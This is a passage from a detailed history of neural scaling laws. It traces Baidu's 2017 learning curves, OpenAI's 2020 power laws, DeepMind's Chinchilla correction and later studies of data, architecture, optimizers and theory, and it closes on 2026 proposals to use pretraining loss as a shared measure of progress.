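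### Whose method it was

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish, does not mention Baidu in his account of how the scaling laws came about. He had spent most of his career as a theoretical physicist and initially doubted that AI was worth working on, but friends who later helped to found Anthropic persuaded him. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young entrepreneurs, Kaplan (2025) said the scaling laws came from asking "the dumbest possible question". He recalled that everyone in the 2010s said big data was important, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. People had also noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better.

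When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. He attributes such questions to his training.

Hestness and colleagues had answered almost the same question about data in 2017 that Kaplan asked, and he knew their paper because he co-authored the 2018 study that cites it. He didn't mention Baidu in his talk, but the talk was short and for a general audience, so the omission is weak evidence about what influenced him. His recollections are also sometimes imprecise. He said in June 2025 that he had worked on AI for about six years, which would mean since 2019, but he was already at OpenAI part of the time in 2018.

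In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) described Baidu's 2017 study and its 2019 follow-up as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". According to the paper's contributions note, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, Child helped write the software for the Transformers, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". Unlike the 2018 paper, the 2020 paper does not thank Hestness or Jun.

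The two teams also worked differently. Hestness and colleagues started from learning theory and searched for the best network at every data size. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without following its molecules. They often kept the full dataset and varied the network, and they added a law for compute. They estimated the least compute needed to reach a given loss by using the critical batch size from their own 2018 study at OpenAI.

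Baidu's influence on the rest is plausible but hard to isolate. Plotting error against scale on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line comes naturally to a physicist, and Cortes and colleagues had done something similar in 1993. Baidu also had people inclined to work this way. Amodei had trained in physics before he went there, and Jesse Engel, whom Diamos credits with the first plot at Baidu, was a materials scientist. While guiding Kaplan's project, Amodei may also have passed on what he had seen at Baidu, but neither man describes such a conversation in these accounts.

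Jun could have learned Baidu's method by using it there and brought it to OpenAI. But Kaplan and colleagues had already published their scaling laws for language before his name appeared on an OpenAI scaling paper, and that paper's author list does not show which part of the work was his.

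## 2019 to 2022: from data curves to laws of data, model size and compute

The 2017 study was mainly about data, and the team adjusted model size to suit the data. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at MIT, OpenAI and DeepMind added model size, and then compute, to the formulas. They broadly agreed on the shape of the curves but disagreed widely on how large a model should be.

### Baidu's forecast

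In their 2019 follow-up, Hestness and colleagues extended the learning curves to accuracies beyond human level. They took their targets from experts and from published estimates of irreducible error. Then they calculated how much more data and how much larger a model each target would require, and how long one pass through the data would take on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100.

| Task | Best result then | Target | Data | Model size | One pass, one chip |
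|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, loss in natural-log units | 3.37 | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Characters, loss in bits | 1.30 | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |
| Translation, word pieces wrong | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 44 years |
| Speech, character error rate | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Images, top-1 error | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

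The data column comes from the slopes. The exponent for images is −0.309, so dividing the error by 3.9 takes 3.9^(1/0.309), or about 81, times as much data. The same calculation for speech gives about 20 times, but the table lists 33.

A more serious problem is that the two language targets lie near estimates of the entropy of English, which no model can go below. Baidu's straight lines do not include this limit, so the factors of 100 and 971 are better read as minimums.

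Hestness and colleagues also worked out how a company might train the word model, which would have 23.8 billion parameters and need 272 gigabytes of memory, on chips that had only 32 gigabytes each. With a leaner version of the network and 2,048 chips, one pass through the data would take about a week, though most of the chips' computing capacity would go unused while they waited for data. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but it was a Transformer, and Baidu's hardware advice for language was about recurrent networks.

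### One formula for data and model size

Baidu's method required a compute-intensive search for the best network at every data size. Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to predict the error of any chosen network trained on any amount of data, using only small training runs.

They used six image datasets and three text datasets. For each one they repeatedly halved the data and repeatedly cut the network to a quarter of its size, which gave a grid of 42 to 49 combinations. They then fitted

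e = A × p^(−a) + B × m^(−b) + c

where p is the number of parameters, m is the amount of data and c is a floor. With plenty of data the second term vanishes, which gives an equation for the plateaus that Baidu's team had seen in 2017. With a very large network the first term vanishes, and the data sets the limit.

A second step accounts for guessing:

error = g × e / √(e² + h²)

Here g is the error of a random guess and h is a constant. When e is much larger than h, the error is close to g. When e is much smaller, the error is proportional to e and the power laws reappear.

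The formula's average error was below 1% on combinations of model and data size left out of the fit. In a harder test on ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia articles, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the largest network's parameters and an eighth of the full data. Its predictions for the larger runs were off by less than 5% on average. But the networks were small, and those for text had at most 41 million parameters.

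By design, the predicted error never rises as the network grows, so the formula gives no best network size for a fixed dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention in a footnote that real errors eventually rise.

### OpenAI's power laws

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Transformers. Unlike a recurrent network, a Transformer lets each position in a text draw directly on all the earlier positions in its window. Their window was 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training text contained about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

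Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. They found that the loss follows a power law in each of data, model size and compute, as long as the other two are not in short supply.

| Quantity in short supply | Loss is proportional to | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
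| Parameters, p | p^(−0.076) | 5% |
| Data, m | m^(−0.095) | 6% |
| Compute, C, divided in the best way | C^(−0.050) | 3% |

The data exponent is close to those Baidu had measured for language, between −0.066 and −0.095. Baidu's came from composite curves, but Kaplan and colleagues got theirs by training a single network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer fell.

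For data and model size together, they fitted

loss = [(P/p)^0.74 + M/m]^0.103

where P and M are constants. The data exponent has moved from 0.095 to 0.103, which gives an idea of how firmly the measurements fix it. If a model grows eightfold, the formula requires about five times as much data to keep overfitting from getting worse. A billion parameters need about 23 billion tokens.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the update. Total compute C is therefore roughly 6 × p × m, where p is the number of parameters and m is the number of tokens. With the same compute, a larger model trains on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 5.4 times larger and trains on 1.9 times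 as much text.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does. But the data exponent comes from training repeatedly on a limited text. For a run on fresh text, Kaplan and colleagues used another formula:

loss = (P/p)^0.077 + (K/S)^0.76

where S is the number of updates and K is a constant. The second term shrinks quickly as training continues, while the first yields only to a much larger model. Most new compute should therefore go into size, and training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above its eventual value. Compared with training to within 2%, this takes a model 2.7 times larger but 65% less compute.

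Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws would eventually contradict each other. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, a loss limited by data can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but under the compute law it falls as C^(−0.05). The two lines cross at about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and the laws must fail by that point. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the loss there might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. Two years later, DeepMind tested the rule with models trained using about 6 × 10^23 operations, close to the crossing.

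### What was new in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues noted that Baidu's 2017 study had found "super-linear scaling of dataset size with model size", meaning that data must grow faster than the model, whereas they found that data could grow more slowly. They added that a paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which appeared after they had finished their work, made similar predictions to their own.

| | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 |
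|---|---|---|
| Error against data | Power laws in four fields | Power law for language |
| Range of data for language | 400-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| Loss against model size | Plateaus, but no law | Power law over a millionfold range |
| Loss against compute | None | Power law |
| Data and model size together | Best size for each dataset | Loss for any pair |
| Network design | Little effect on the slope | Depth and width matter little at a given size |
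| Main use | Planning data and hardware | Dividing a compute budget |

The data curve was the least original part of the OpenAI paper. Its range was only about two and a half times Baidu's, and the joint formula fitted the smallest dataset badly. The laws for model size and compute were a larger step because researchers could use them to decide what to train with a given budget, as well as to describe learning curves, though the resulting advice was soon challenged.

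### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, many of them much larger than OpenAI's.

They answered it in three ways. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets and tried many model sizes within each. Plotted against model size, the loss formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size for that budget. Finally, they fitted all the results with

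loss = E + A/p^a + B/m^b

This is Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula without the correction for guessing. To find the best division, set m = C/(6p) and look for the value of p that gives the lowest loss. At that point a × A/p^a equals b × B/m^b, and therefore

best p ∝ C^(b/(a + b))

best m ∝ C^(a/(a + b))

If a and b are equal, model size and the amount of data both grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with OpenAI's 0.73.

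DeepMind already had Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This was the only comparison at that scale, and Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm, but the gap was large and appeared on nearly every test.

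The third method gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for its exponent, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data and challenged the intervals. The blog post *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged a mistake in the fitting, and that the corrected result agrees better with the other two methods.

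### Different questions about model size

Expressed as growth with data, the rules look like this:

| Rule | Best or largest model grows as | If the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu: lowest error on a fixed dataset | m^0.57 to m^0.92 | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| OpenAI: largest model without much overfitting | m^1.35 | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI: lowest loss for fixed compute | m^2.7 | 6.5 times |
| DeepMind: lowest loss for fixed compute | m^0.85 to m^1.0 | 1.8 to 2 times |

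Only the last two rows concern the same question. Baidu's researchers fixed the data and set no limit on compute, so each network could pass over the data any number of times. Overfitting limited model size. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and assumed an endless supply of fresh text. Their models hardly overfit, because they never trained on the same text twice. A model could still be too large, because it would use up the compute budget before it had trained on enough text.

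For 768 million words of text, Baidu's 2019 formula gives a best word-level language model of about a billion parameters. That text is roughly 1.1 billion tokens, so Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives a best size of about 54 million, some 20 times smaller. Baidu's best size grows more slowly with data, but the two rules would give the same size only at several trillion words.

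Baidu never compared models at equal compute, so it should not be credited with finding Chinchilla's rule five years early. Applying its rule to single passes through the data, though, would make model size grow as C^0.36 to C^0.48, where C is compute. Those exponents are closer to DeepMind's 0.50 than OpenAI's 0.73 is.

OpenAI's rule for overfitting also measures something different from Baidu's exponents. Kaplan and colleagues used dropout and stopped each run early, so they expected a larger model to do at least as well as a smaller one on any dataset. Their exponent of 1.35 describes how large a model can get before a shortage of data noticeably limits its performance. Baidu's exponents describe the model size that gives the lowest error in networks trained without most of the usual protection against overfitting.

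### Why OpenAI's allocation was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed OpenAI's different result to its learning rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a training run, and OpenAI had used the same schedule for every model. The loss measured halfway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a shorter run that has completed its own schedule, so training on less data looked worse than it was.

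Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced OpenAI's result on two datasets and then corrected one feature at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The gap arose because OpenAI had left the network's last layer out of its compute count, used too long a warmup for small models, and not tuned the training settings for each model size. Carefully lowering the learning rate turned out not to be essential.

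The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should be trained on only 200 million tokens, so its training would end about an eighth of the way through the warmup. Small models therefore seemed to need far more data than they actually needed.

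Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to OpenAI's decision not to count embeddings and to the small size of its models. For example, with OpenAI's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network of 4 layers and width 256 has about 3 million non-embedding parameters and 13 million embedding parameters. A network of 36 layers and width 1,280 has 708 million and 64 million, respectively. The larger network has 225 times as many non-embedding parameters but only 48 times as many in total. Counting only non-embedding parameters therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster than it does, though the distortion fades once models are large.

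*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, June 2026) reviewed the field and included a section on reconciling the two results. In July, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI when the company published its laws, wrote in a blog post that a bug had made the original law wrong. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* (roughly "OpenAI collapses: bug found in the original scaling law, a trillion in compute burned for nothing"), expanded this into a claim that OpenAI had misled the whole industry, and blamed the learning-rate schedule, among other things.

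*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* replies that the schedule is the one explanation experiments had ruled out. It adds that Almeida admits he missed the problem too and asks only for a corrective note on the paper. "Bug" is a harsh word for at least part of the problem. Kaplan and colleagues openly stated that they left out embeddings because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Their mistake was to extend a rule fitted to small models, measured without embeddings, to much larger ones.

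The mistake affected GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, not 300 billion. Companies have since used far more text per parameter. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users and the savings can cover the cost of the extra training.

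### Back to fixed data

Chinchilla's rule assumes that fresh text is always available. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, note that compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, and they add a penalty for overfitting on repeated data. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, argue that Chinchilla's formula fits only training that makes a single pass over abundant data. Researchers are thus returning to Baidu's question of what to do with a fixed dataset, now with more compute.

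In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers limited their models to 200 million tokens. With standard training, the models overfitted as they grew. The researchers then tuned weight decay, a form of regularization, for each model size, and the loss kept falling as a power law in model size up to about seven parameters per token, or 140 times Chinchilla's ratio. The best weight decay for the largest models was 30 times the usual value.

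Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarize a paper led by Ethan Baron that goes further. Their formula for the loss is

loss = E + A/p^a + B/(mR)^b + Q × (R − 1)^d × (p/m^g)^k − gain from ensembling

where m is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes over them. With one pass and one model, the last two terms disappear and Chinchilla's formula remains. With repeated passes, the fourth term penalizes models that are too large for their data.

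This formula helps connect Baidu's result with the later ones. For a fixed number of passes and without ensembling, the best model size balances the second term against the fourth and grows as m^(gk/(a + k)). If g is 1, meaning the penalty depends on parameters per token, the exponent is below 1, as Baidu found. But the strength of the penalty also depends on regularization. Baidu's team had removed most regularization, so with more of it the same data could probably have supported larger models.

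Ensembling means averaging the predictions of several models. Vegesna and colleagues ensembled copies of a model saved at different points in one training run, which requires no extra training, and they also combined separately trained models. They fitted rules for how weight decay should rise with model size and the number of passes over the data. The rules still predicted close to the best settings at 16 times the compute used to fit them.

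For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's rule gives a model of 250 billion parameters, however much compute is available. At 10^29 operations, the new formula gives a total of about 1.7 quadrillion parameters across all the models in the ensemble, nearly 7,000 times as many. This is an enormous extrapolation, because the compute is about 170,000 times what Chinchilla used and one of the datasets behind the fit had 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 5 trillion.

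## 2020 to 2026: whether better models can change the exponent

OpenAI and DeepMind fitted their laws to Transformers, so those laws provide little evidence about other designs. Hestness and colleagues had claimed more broadly in 2017 that a better architecture or optimizer lowers the learning curve without changing its slope. They based this claim on a few comparisons, all between recurrent networks.

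A difference in exponent matters more the further a company scales up. Suppose two designs start with the same error, but one has an exponent of −0.10 and the other −0.11. After a thousandfold increase in data for the steeper design, the shallower one needs twice as much data to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs four times as much. If the exponents were equal, the worse design would need the same multiple of the data at every scale.

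### Translation

The closest test of the claim comes from translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, measured 20 learning curves at Google, mostly for English to German, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. That is over a hundred times as much data as Baidu had used for translation. They fitted each curve with

loss = α × (1/m + c)^p

where m is the number of sentence pairs in millions and c depends on the network's capacity. While 1/m is much larger than c, the loss follows a power law with exponent −p. Once m is large, the loss levels off at α × c^p.

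Three of the networks had different designs but about 300 million parameters each, and the same exponent, −0.285, fitted all three. The plateaus below are derived from the fitted values.

| Network | α | c | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder and decoder | 1.969 | 0.057 | 0.87 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 2.011 | 0.078 | 0.97 |
| Transformer decoder only | 1.817 | 0.110 | 0.97 |

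When data is scarce, the LSTM hybrid needs only about 8% more data than the full Transformer. The decoder-only network needs about a quarter less than the full Transformer, but it runs out of capacity sooner, and its curve crosses the full Transformer's at roughly 9 million sentence pairs. Testing designs on a small subset, as Hestness and colleagues had proposed, would therefore lead to choosing the wrong network for the full dataset, even though the exponents are the same. Their proposal, however, assumed that the networks would grow with the data.

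Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of encoder and decoder layers, in networks of 170 to 800 million parameters. The same α and p fitted all five combinations, and only c changed.

This is good evidence for Baidu's claim, with two reservations. Bansal and colleagues imposed a shared exponent and found it fitted well, which is weaker evidence than fitting each exponent separately and finding them equal. With α and c free to vary, a small difference in slope could go unnoticed. The hybrid also keeps a Transformer encoder, so only half of the network differs in the comparison. Bansal and colleagues say they don't know whether the result would hold for very different architectures.

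Google's researchers describe Baidu's translation exponents as similar to their own, which is true of the exponents for Baidu's fixed-size networks, −0.300 and −0.360. Baidu's composite exponent of −0.128 is arguably the better comparison because, like Google's, it describes the whole error of networks large enough for their data. It is less than half as steep as Google's. But Baidu counted wrong word pieces and Google measured cross-entropy loss, so the exponents need not agree.

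### Speech

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), an Amazon study, compared LSTMs and Transformers on 23,000 hours of untranscribed voice commands recorded in people's homes. The networks learned to predict short stretches of sound, and the loss was the absolute difference between the predicted and actual sound.

Here the slopes differed, with the part of the loss above the floor falling as compute to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for Transformers. Halving that part takes about 64 times as much compute with LSTMs and about 34 times with Transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the Transformers improved faster and would overtake them as both grew.

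But these exponents describe loss against compute, while Baidu's claim was about data. A design that makes better use of extra parameters can have a steeper compute curve without a steeper learning curve. Droppo and Elibol measured a learning curve only for the Transformer.

The slopes also depend on the floor, which was hard to estimate precisely. Droppo and Elibol estimated it as 0.306 from the compute curves and 0.316 from the curves for data and model size. According to their fitted formula, a Transformer trained on 180 hours had a loss of about 0.335. The difference between the two estimates is therefore about half the gap between that model's loss and the higher floor. The same floor fitted both architectures, which supports another of Baidu's ideas, that irreducible error is a property of the task.

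### Architectures for language

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the widest comparison of architectures. Sharan Narang, second author of the 2017 Baidu study, was a co-author. The team trained more than 100 models with over ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and concluded that scaling "differs greatly from model to model".

The paper fits a straight line to performance against computation for each design. The ordinary Transformer's line was the steepest, with a slope of 0.54. The Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, had a slope of only 0.25. The Transformer's figure matches the drop in loss for each tenfold increase in computation, with loss on a linear scale, so these slopes are not power-law exponents. Two power laws with the same exponent but different offsets would have different slopes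 on such a plot.

When both axes are logarithmic, the published losses still fall more steeply for the Transformer than for a network of lightweight convolutions. At the smallest size, the losses were almost the same, 2.47 for the Transformer and 2.50 for the convolutions. At the largest size, between two and three billion parameters, they were 1.49 and 1.75. The exponents calculated from these two sizes are about −0.13 for the Transformer and −0.09 for the convolutions.

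But Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps on the same text, so they varied the size of the network but not the amount of data. They also used one training recipe, taken from earlier work on Transformers, for all the designs. Poorly chosen settings may have held back some of the less familiar designs, as they held back Baidu's largest models. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a poor way to scale the largest Switch Transformer, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

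OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper also compared LSTMs with Transformers by model size. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context. Transformers kept improving throughout their 1,024-token window. An architecture can therefore perform worse, however many parameters it has, because it can't use some of the information in the text. Baidu's two kinds of word model were both recurrent and probably shared this weakness, so their equal slopes are less surprising than they looked in 2017.

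### Optimizers and newer designs

In 2017 the Baidu team found almost the same exponent for SGD and Adam. Language models are now usually trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The best-known alternative is Muon, which evens out the strength of each update across different directions.

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) collects several comparisons of Muon and AdamW on language models. In one, Muon needed 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. In another, Muon-type methods kept an advantage of about 1.4 times between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the researchers scaled the settings carefully. In a third, the advantage shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A steeper exponent would make the advantage grow with scale, and none of these results shows that.

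Ramani and Jain found different exponents for different optimizers in a simulation. They used a very simple network in which only the last layer learns, and measured how its loss fell as they made it larger. The exponent was −0.12 for plain gradient descent, −0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and −0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. The first two are within each other's margins of error, but the third is clearly steeper.

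Ramani and Jain argue that this is more than a difference in speed. That is doubtful, because training only the last layer is a linear regression, and with enough examples all three methods would eventually reach the same solution. Their runs stopped after 2,000 steps, when plain gradient descent was still far from fitting the weaker patterns in the data. Real training runs also stop early, so the effect could matter in practice, but they have not tested it on a language model.

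Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the exponents are fixed for a broad class of networks and that researchers should study the coefficients, which correspond to Baidu's offsets. On this view, the Muon optimizer brings a constant gain, and looped Transformers, which pass the data through the same layers several times, should do the same.

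*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that some changes to such networks improve the exponent of loss against compute. One is doubling the number of passes through the core layers partway through training. The advantage over a network with a fixed number of passes rose from 1.09 times to 1.16 times as the scale increased. If compute rose tenfold between those two measurements, the exponent would be less than 3% steeper, and if compute rose more than that, the difference would be smaller. Using separate parameters for each pass, or making the network deeper and narrower, changed only the constant.

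Baidu's team could easily have missed a difference that small, since the exponents of its own two word models are 6% apart. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) found laws of the same form across architectures and training algorithms, but the exponents depended on both. The claim that better models "only shift" the error was therefore too strong as a general statement. For error as a function of training data, the evidence since 2017 mostly supports it. None of these studies found a new architecture or optimizer that makes a large language model's learning curve much steeper.

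### Changing the data

In translation, Bansal and colleagues tried both of the Baidu team's ideas for making the slope of the learning curve steeper, filtering the data and generating artificial examples, but neither made it steeper.

The filtering experiments started with about 750 million English–German sentence pairs from the web, many of them misaligned or badly translated. One filter kept about 300 million pairs and another kept half. The same exponent, −0.278, fitted the learning curves for the raw data and both filtered sets. Filtering only lowered the offset, and the three curves approached the same plateau.

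According to the fitted offsets, when data is scarce, a million pairs from the stricter filter are as useful as about 1.8 million raw pairs, but producing them takes 2.5 million raw pairs. For the other filter, the figures are 1.5 million and 2 million. Filtering therefore saves training time but makes a fixed collection of text less useful.

The artificial examples came from back-translation. A second network translated real German sentences into English, and the main network trained on the pairs to translate English into German. The learning curve was shallower with this data, with an exponent of just under −0.2 instead of about −0.28. Halving the loss would take more than 30 times as much artificial data, compared with 12 times as much human translation. Using a larger network to produce the artificial sentences lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper. The translating network probably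 repeats its own mistakes, which more of its output can't correct.

When Bansal and colleagues added random errors by scrambling characters, deleting words or mismatching some of the sentences, the exponent stayed near −0.30, but the network's plateau was much higher when the errors were on the German side.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing training examples by how much a network can learn from them. Under a power law, each new random example helps less than the one before, since the network has already learned most of what it contains. The alarm that trips at an unknown temperature is an extreme case. Of a thousand random examples, only the closest one on each side of the cutoff affects the answer. Choosing each new example in the middle of the remaining gap would halve the error every time, so the error would fall exponentially.

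Sorscher and colleagues showed that, in theory, pruning a dataset can have a similar effect, but only if the examples can be ranked reliably and the share kept shrinks as the dataset grows. It is best to keep easy examples if the dataset is small and hard ones if it is large. Keeping a constant share, as Google's translation filters did, should not change the exponent.

"Beyond neural scaling laws: beating power law scaling via data pruning" (2022) reported better-than-power-law curves for ResNets on ImageNet and on two sets of smaller images. Those curves plot error against the amount of data kept after pruning, and someone still has to collect and rank the full dataset first. The method can reduce the cost of training, but it doesn't help a company that is short of data.

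A later paper, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), examined existing methods that score each example and keep those with the best scores. Performance dropped sharply when 30% or less of the data remained, where the largest gains should appear, and the paper concludes that such methods cannot beat the power law. One likely reason is that a small set of unusual examples no longer resembles the test data. Neither paper tested pruning on web-scale text, so its effect on the learning curves of large language models is still unknown.

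### Dimension, frequency and context

If the data sets the exponent, it should be possible to calculate the exponent from the data. In the oldest current theory, which is geometric, a network fills in the gaps between its training examples. The region that real examples occupy within the space of all possible examples is called the "data manifold", and its dimension, d, is the number of independent ways in which the examples vary.

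With m examples, the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbor shrinks as m^(−1/d). If a network joins known points with straight pieces, its error between them grows as the square of that distance. The squared error grows as the fourth power of the distance, so the loss falls as m^(−4/d).

Bahri and colleagues connect the exponent to a spectrum, a list of the patterns in the data from strongest to weakest. Suppose the strength of the i-th pattern falls as i^(−(1+a)) and m examples are enough to learn roughly the first m patterns. The total strength of the remaining patterns is then proportional to m^(−a), which gives the learning curve. Data with more dimensions has more weak patterns, so a is smaller and the curve is shallower.

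By the 4/d rule, where d is the dimension of the data, Baidu's exponent of −0.35 for image loss would correspond to about 11 dimensions, and −0.07 for words to about 57. These numbers are plausible, but they are calculated from the exponents, so testing the theory would require a separate measurement of d. The theory offers a reason why Google's three translation networks had the same slope, since changing the architecture need not change the dimension of the data.

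In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues instead suppose that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, starting with the most often useful. A network with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the skills it hasn't learned contribute a loss of about n^(−a). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is −a.

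For data, suppose the network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. In m examples, the k-th skill appears about m × k^(−(1+a)) times, so the network can learn roughly the first m^(1/(1+a)) skills. The loss then falls as m^(−a/(1+a)), a little more slowly than with model size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which links this theory to those based on the data's distribution, has the same data exponent.

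OpenAI's measurements from 2020 do not fit this relation well. Its model-size exponent of −0.076 would imply a data exponent of −0.071, but it measured −0.095. The implied value is close to Baidu's −0.066 and −0.070 for words, probably by chance, because it comes from different text and a different kind of network. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their theory on artificial tasks. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills automatically. The frequencies of those skills roughly followed the power law implied by the model's scaling exponent, though they call this match tentative.

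Both theories rely on a power law in the data, either in its spectrum or in the frequency of skills. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that power-law scaling does not always require this. They trained Transformers to predict random walks on networks of connected points, and the loss followed a power law even though the correlations in the data did not. A theory that correctly explains scaling in language may therefore not explain scaling in general.

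In the 2026 derivation from the statistics of language, more data lets a model use words from further back. This derivation comes closest to a real prediction because its two inputs are measured in the text. One input, how quickly the next word becomes easier to guess with more context, was the same for several model designs, including one that is not a Transformer. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks belong to a class with the same exponents but different offsets. They expect shallow networks and simple word-counting models to fall outside this class and learn more slowly. That would be consistent with both Baidu's parallel lines and the crossing curves of Banko and Brill's simple learners.

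None of these theories predicted Baidu's numbers in advance. The exponents from Cagnetta and colleagues, which describe only the loss above the floor, may still be compatible with those numbers. Suppose a word model's loss starts at 5 and approaches a floor of 2.2 with the exponent of −0.141 that they calculated for Wikipedia. After a 400-fold increase in data, the loss is 3.4, about the same as under a power law with no floor and Baidu's exponent of about −0.065. In between, the two curves differ by at most about 2%. A floor of 2.2 is not far from the 2.48 that Hestness and colleagues chose in 2019 as a target near the entropy of English. Baidu's shallow slope for words could therefore be partly the result of fitting the curve without a floor, but checking this would require measuring both statistics on Baidu's own text.

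### Loss as a yardstick in 2026

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That trend plots loss against release date, so it can't show whether an exponent changed or OpenAI used more compute and better methods. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will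 be after pretraining. But pretraining loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) (roughly "Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 almost the same loss but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. Comparing companies is also difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that a model that splits text into more tokens has a lower loss per token. Even within one company, a predictable loss indicates how well the next model will predict text on average, and usually means that it will be more capable, but doesn't show which new abilities it will have. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at the next levels of loss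 and says he doesn't know what they will be.

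## 2017 to 2026: why the paper drew little notice, and the dispute over credit

Baidu's researchers published their learning curves for four fields in December 2017, but few people outside their specialty discussed them for the next two years.

### The first readers

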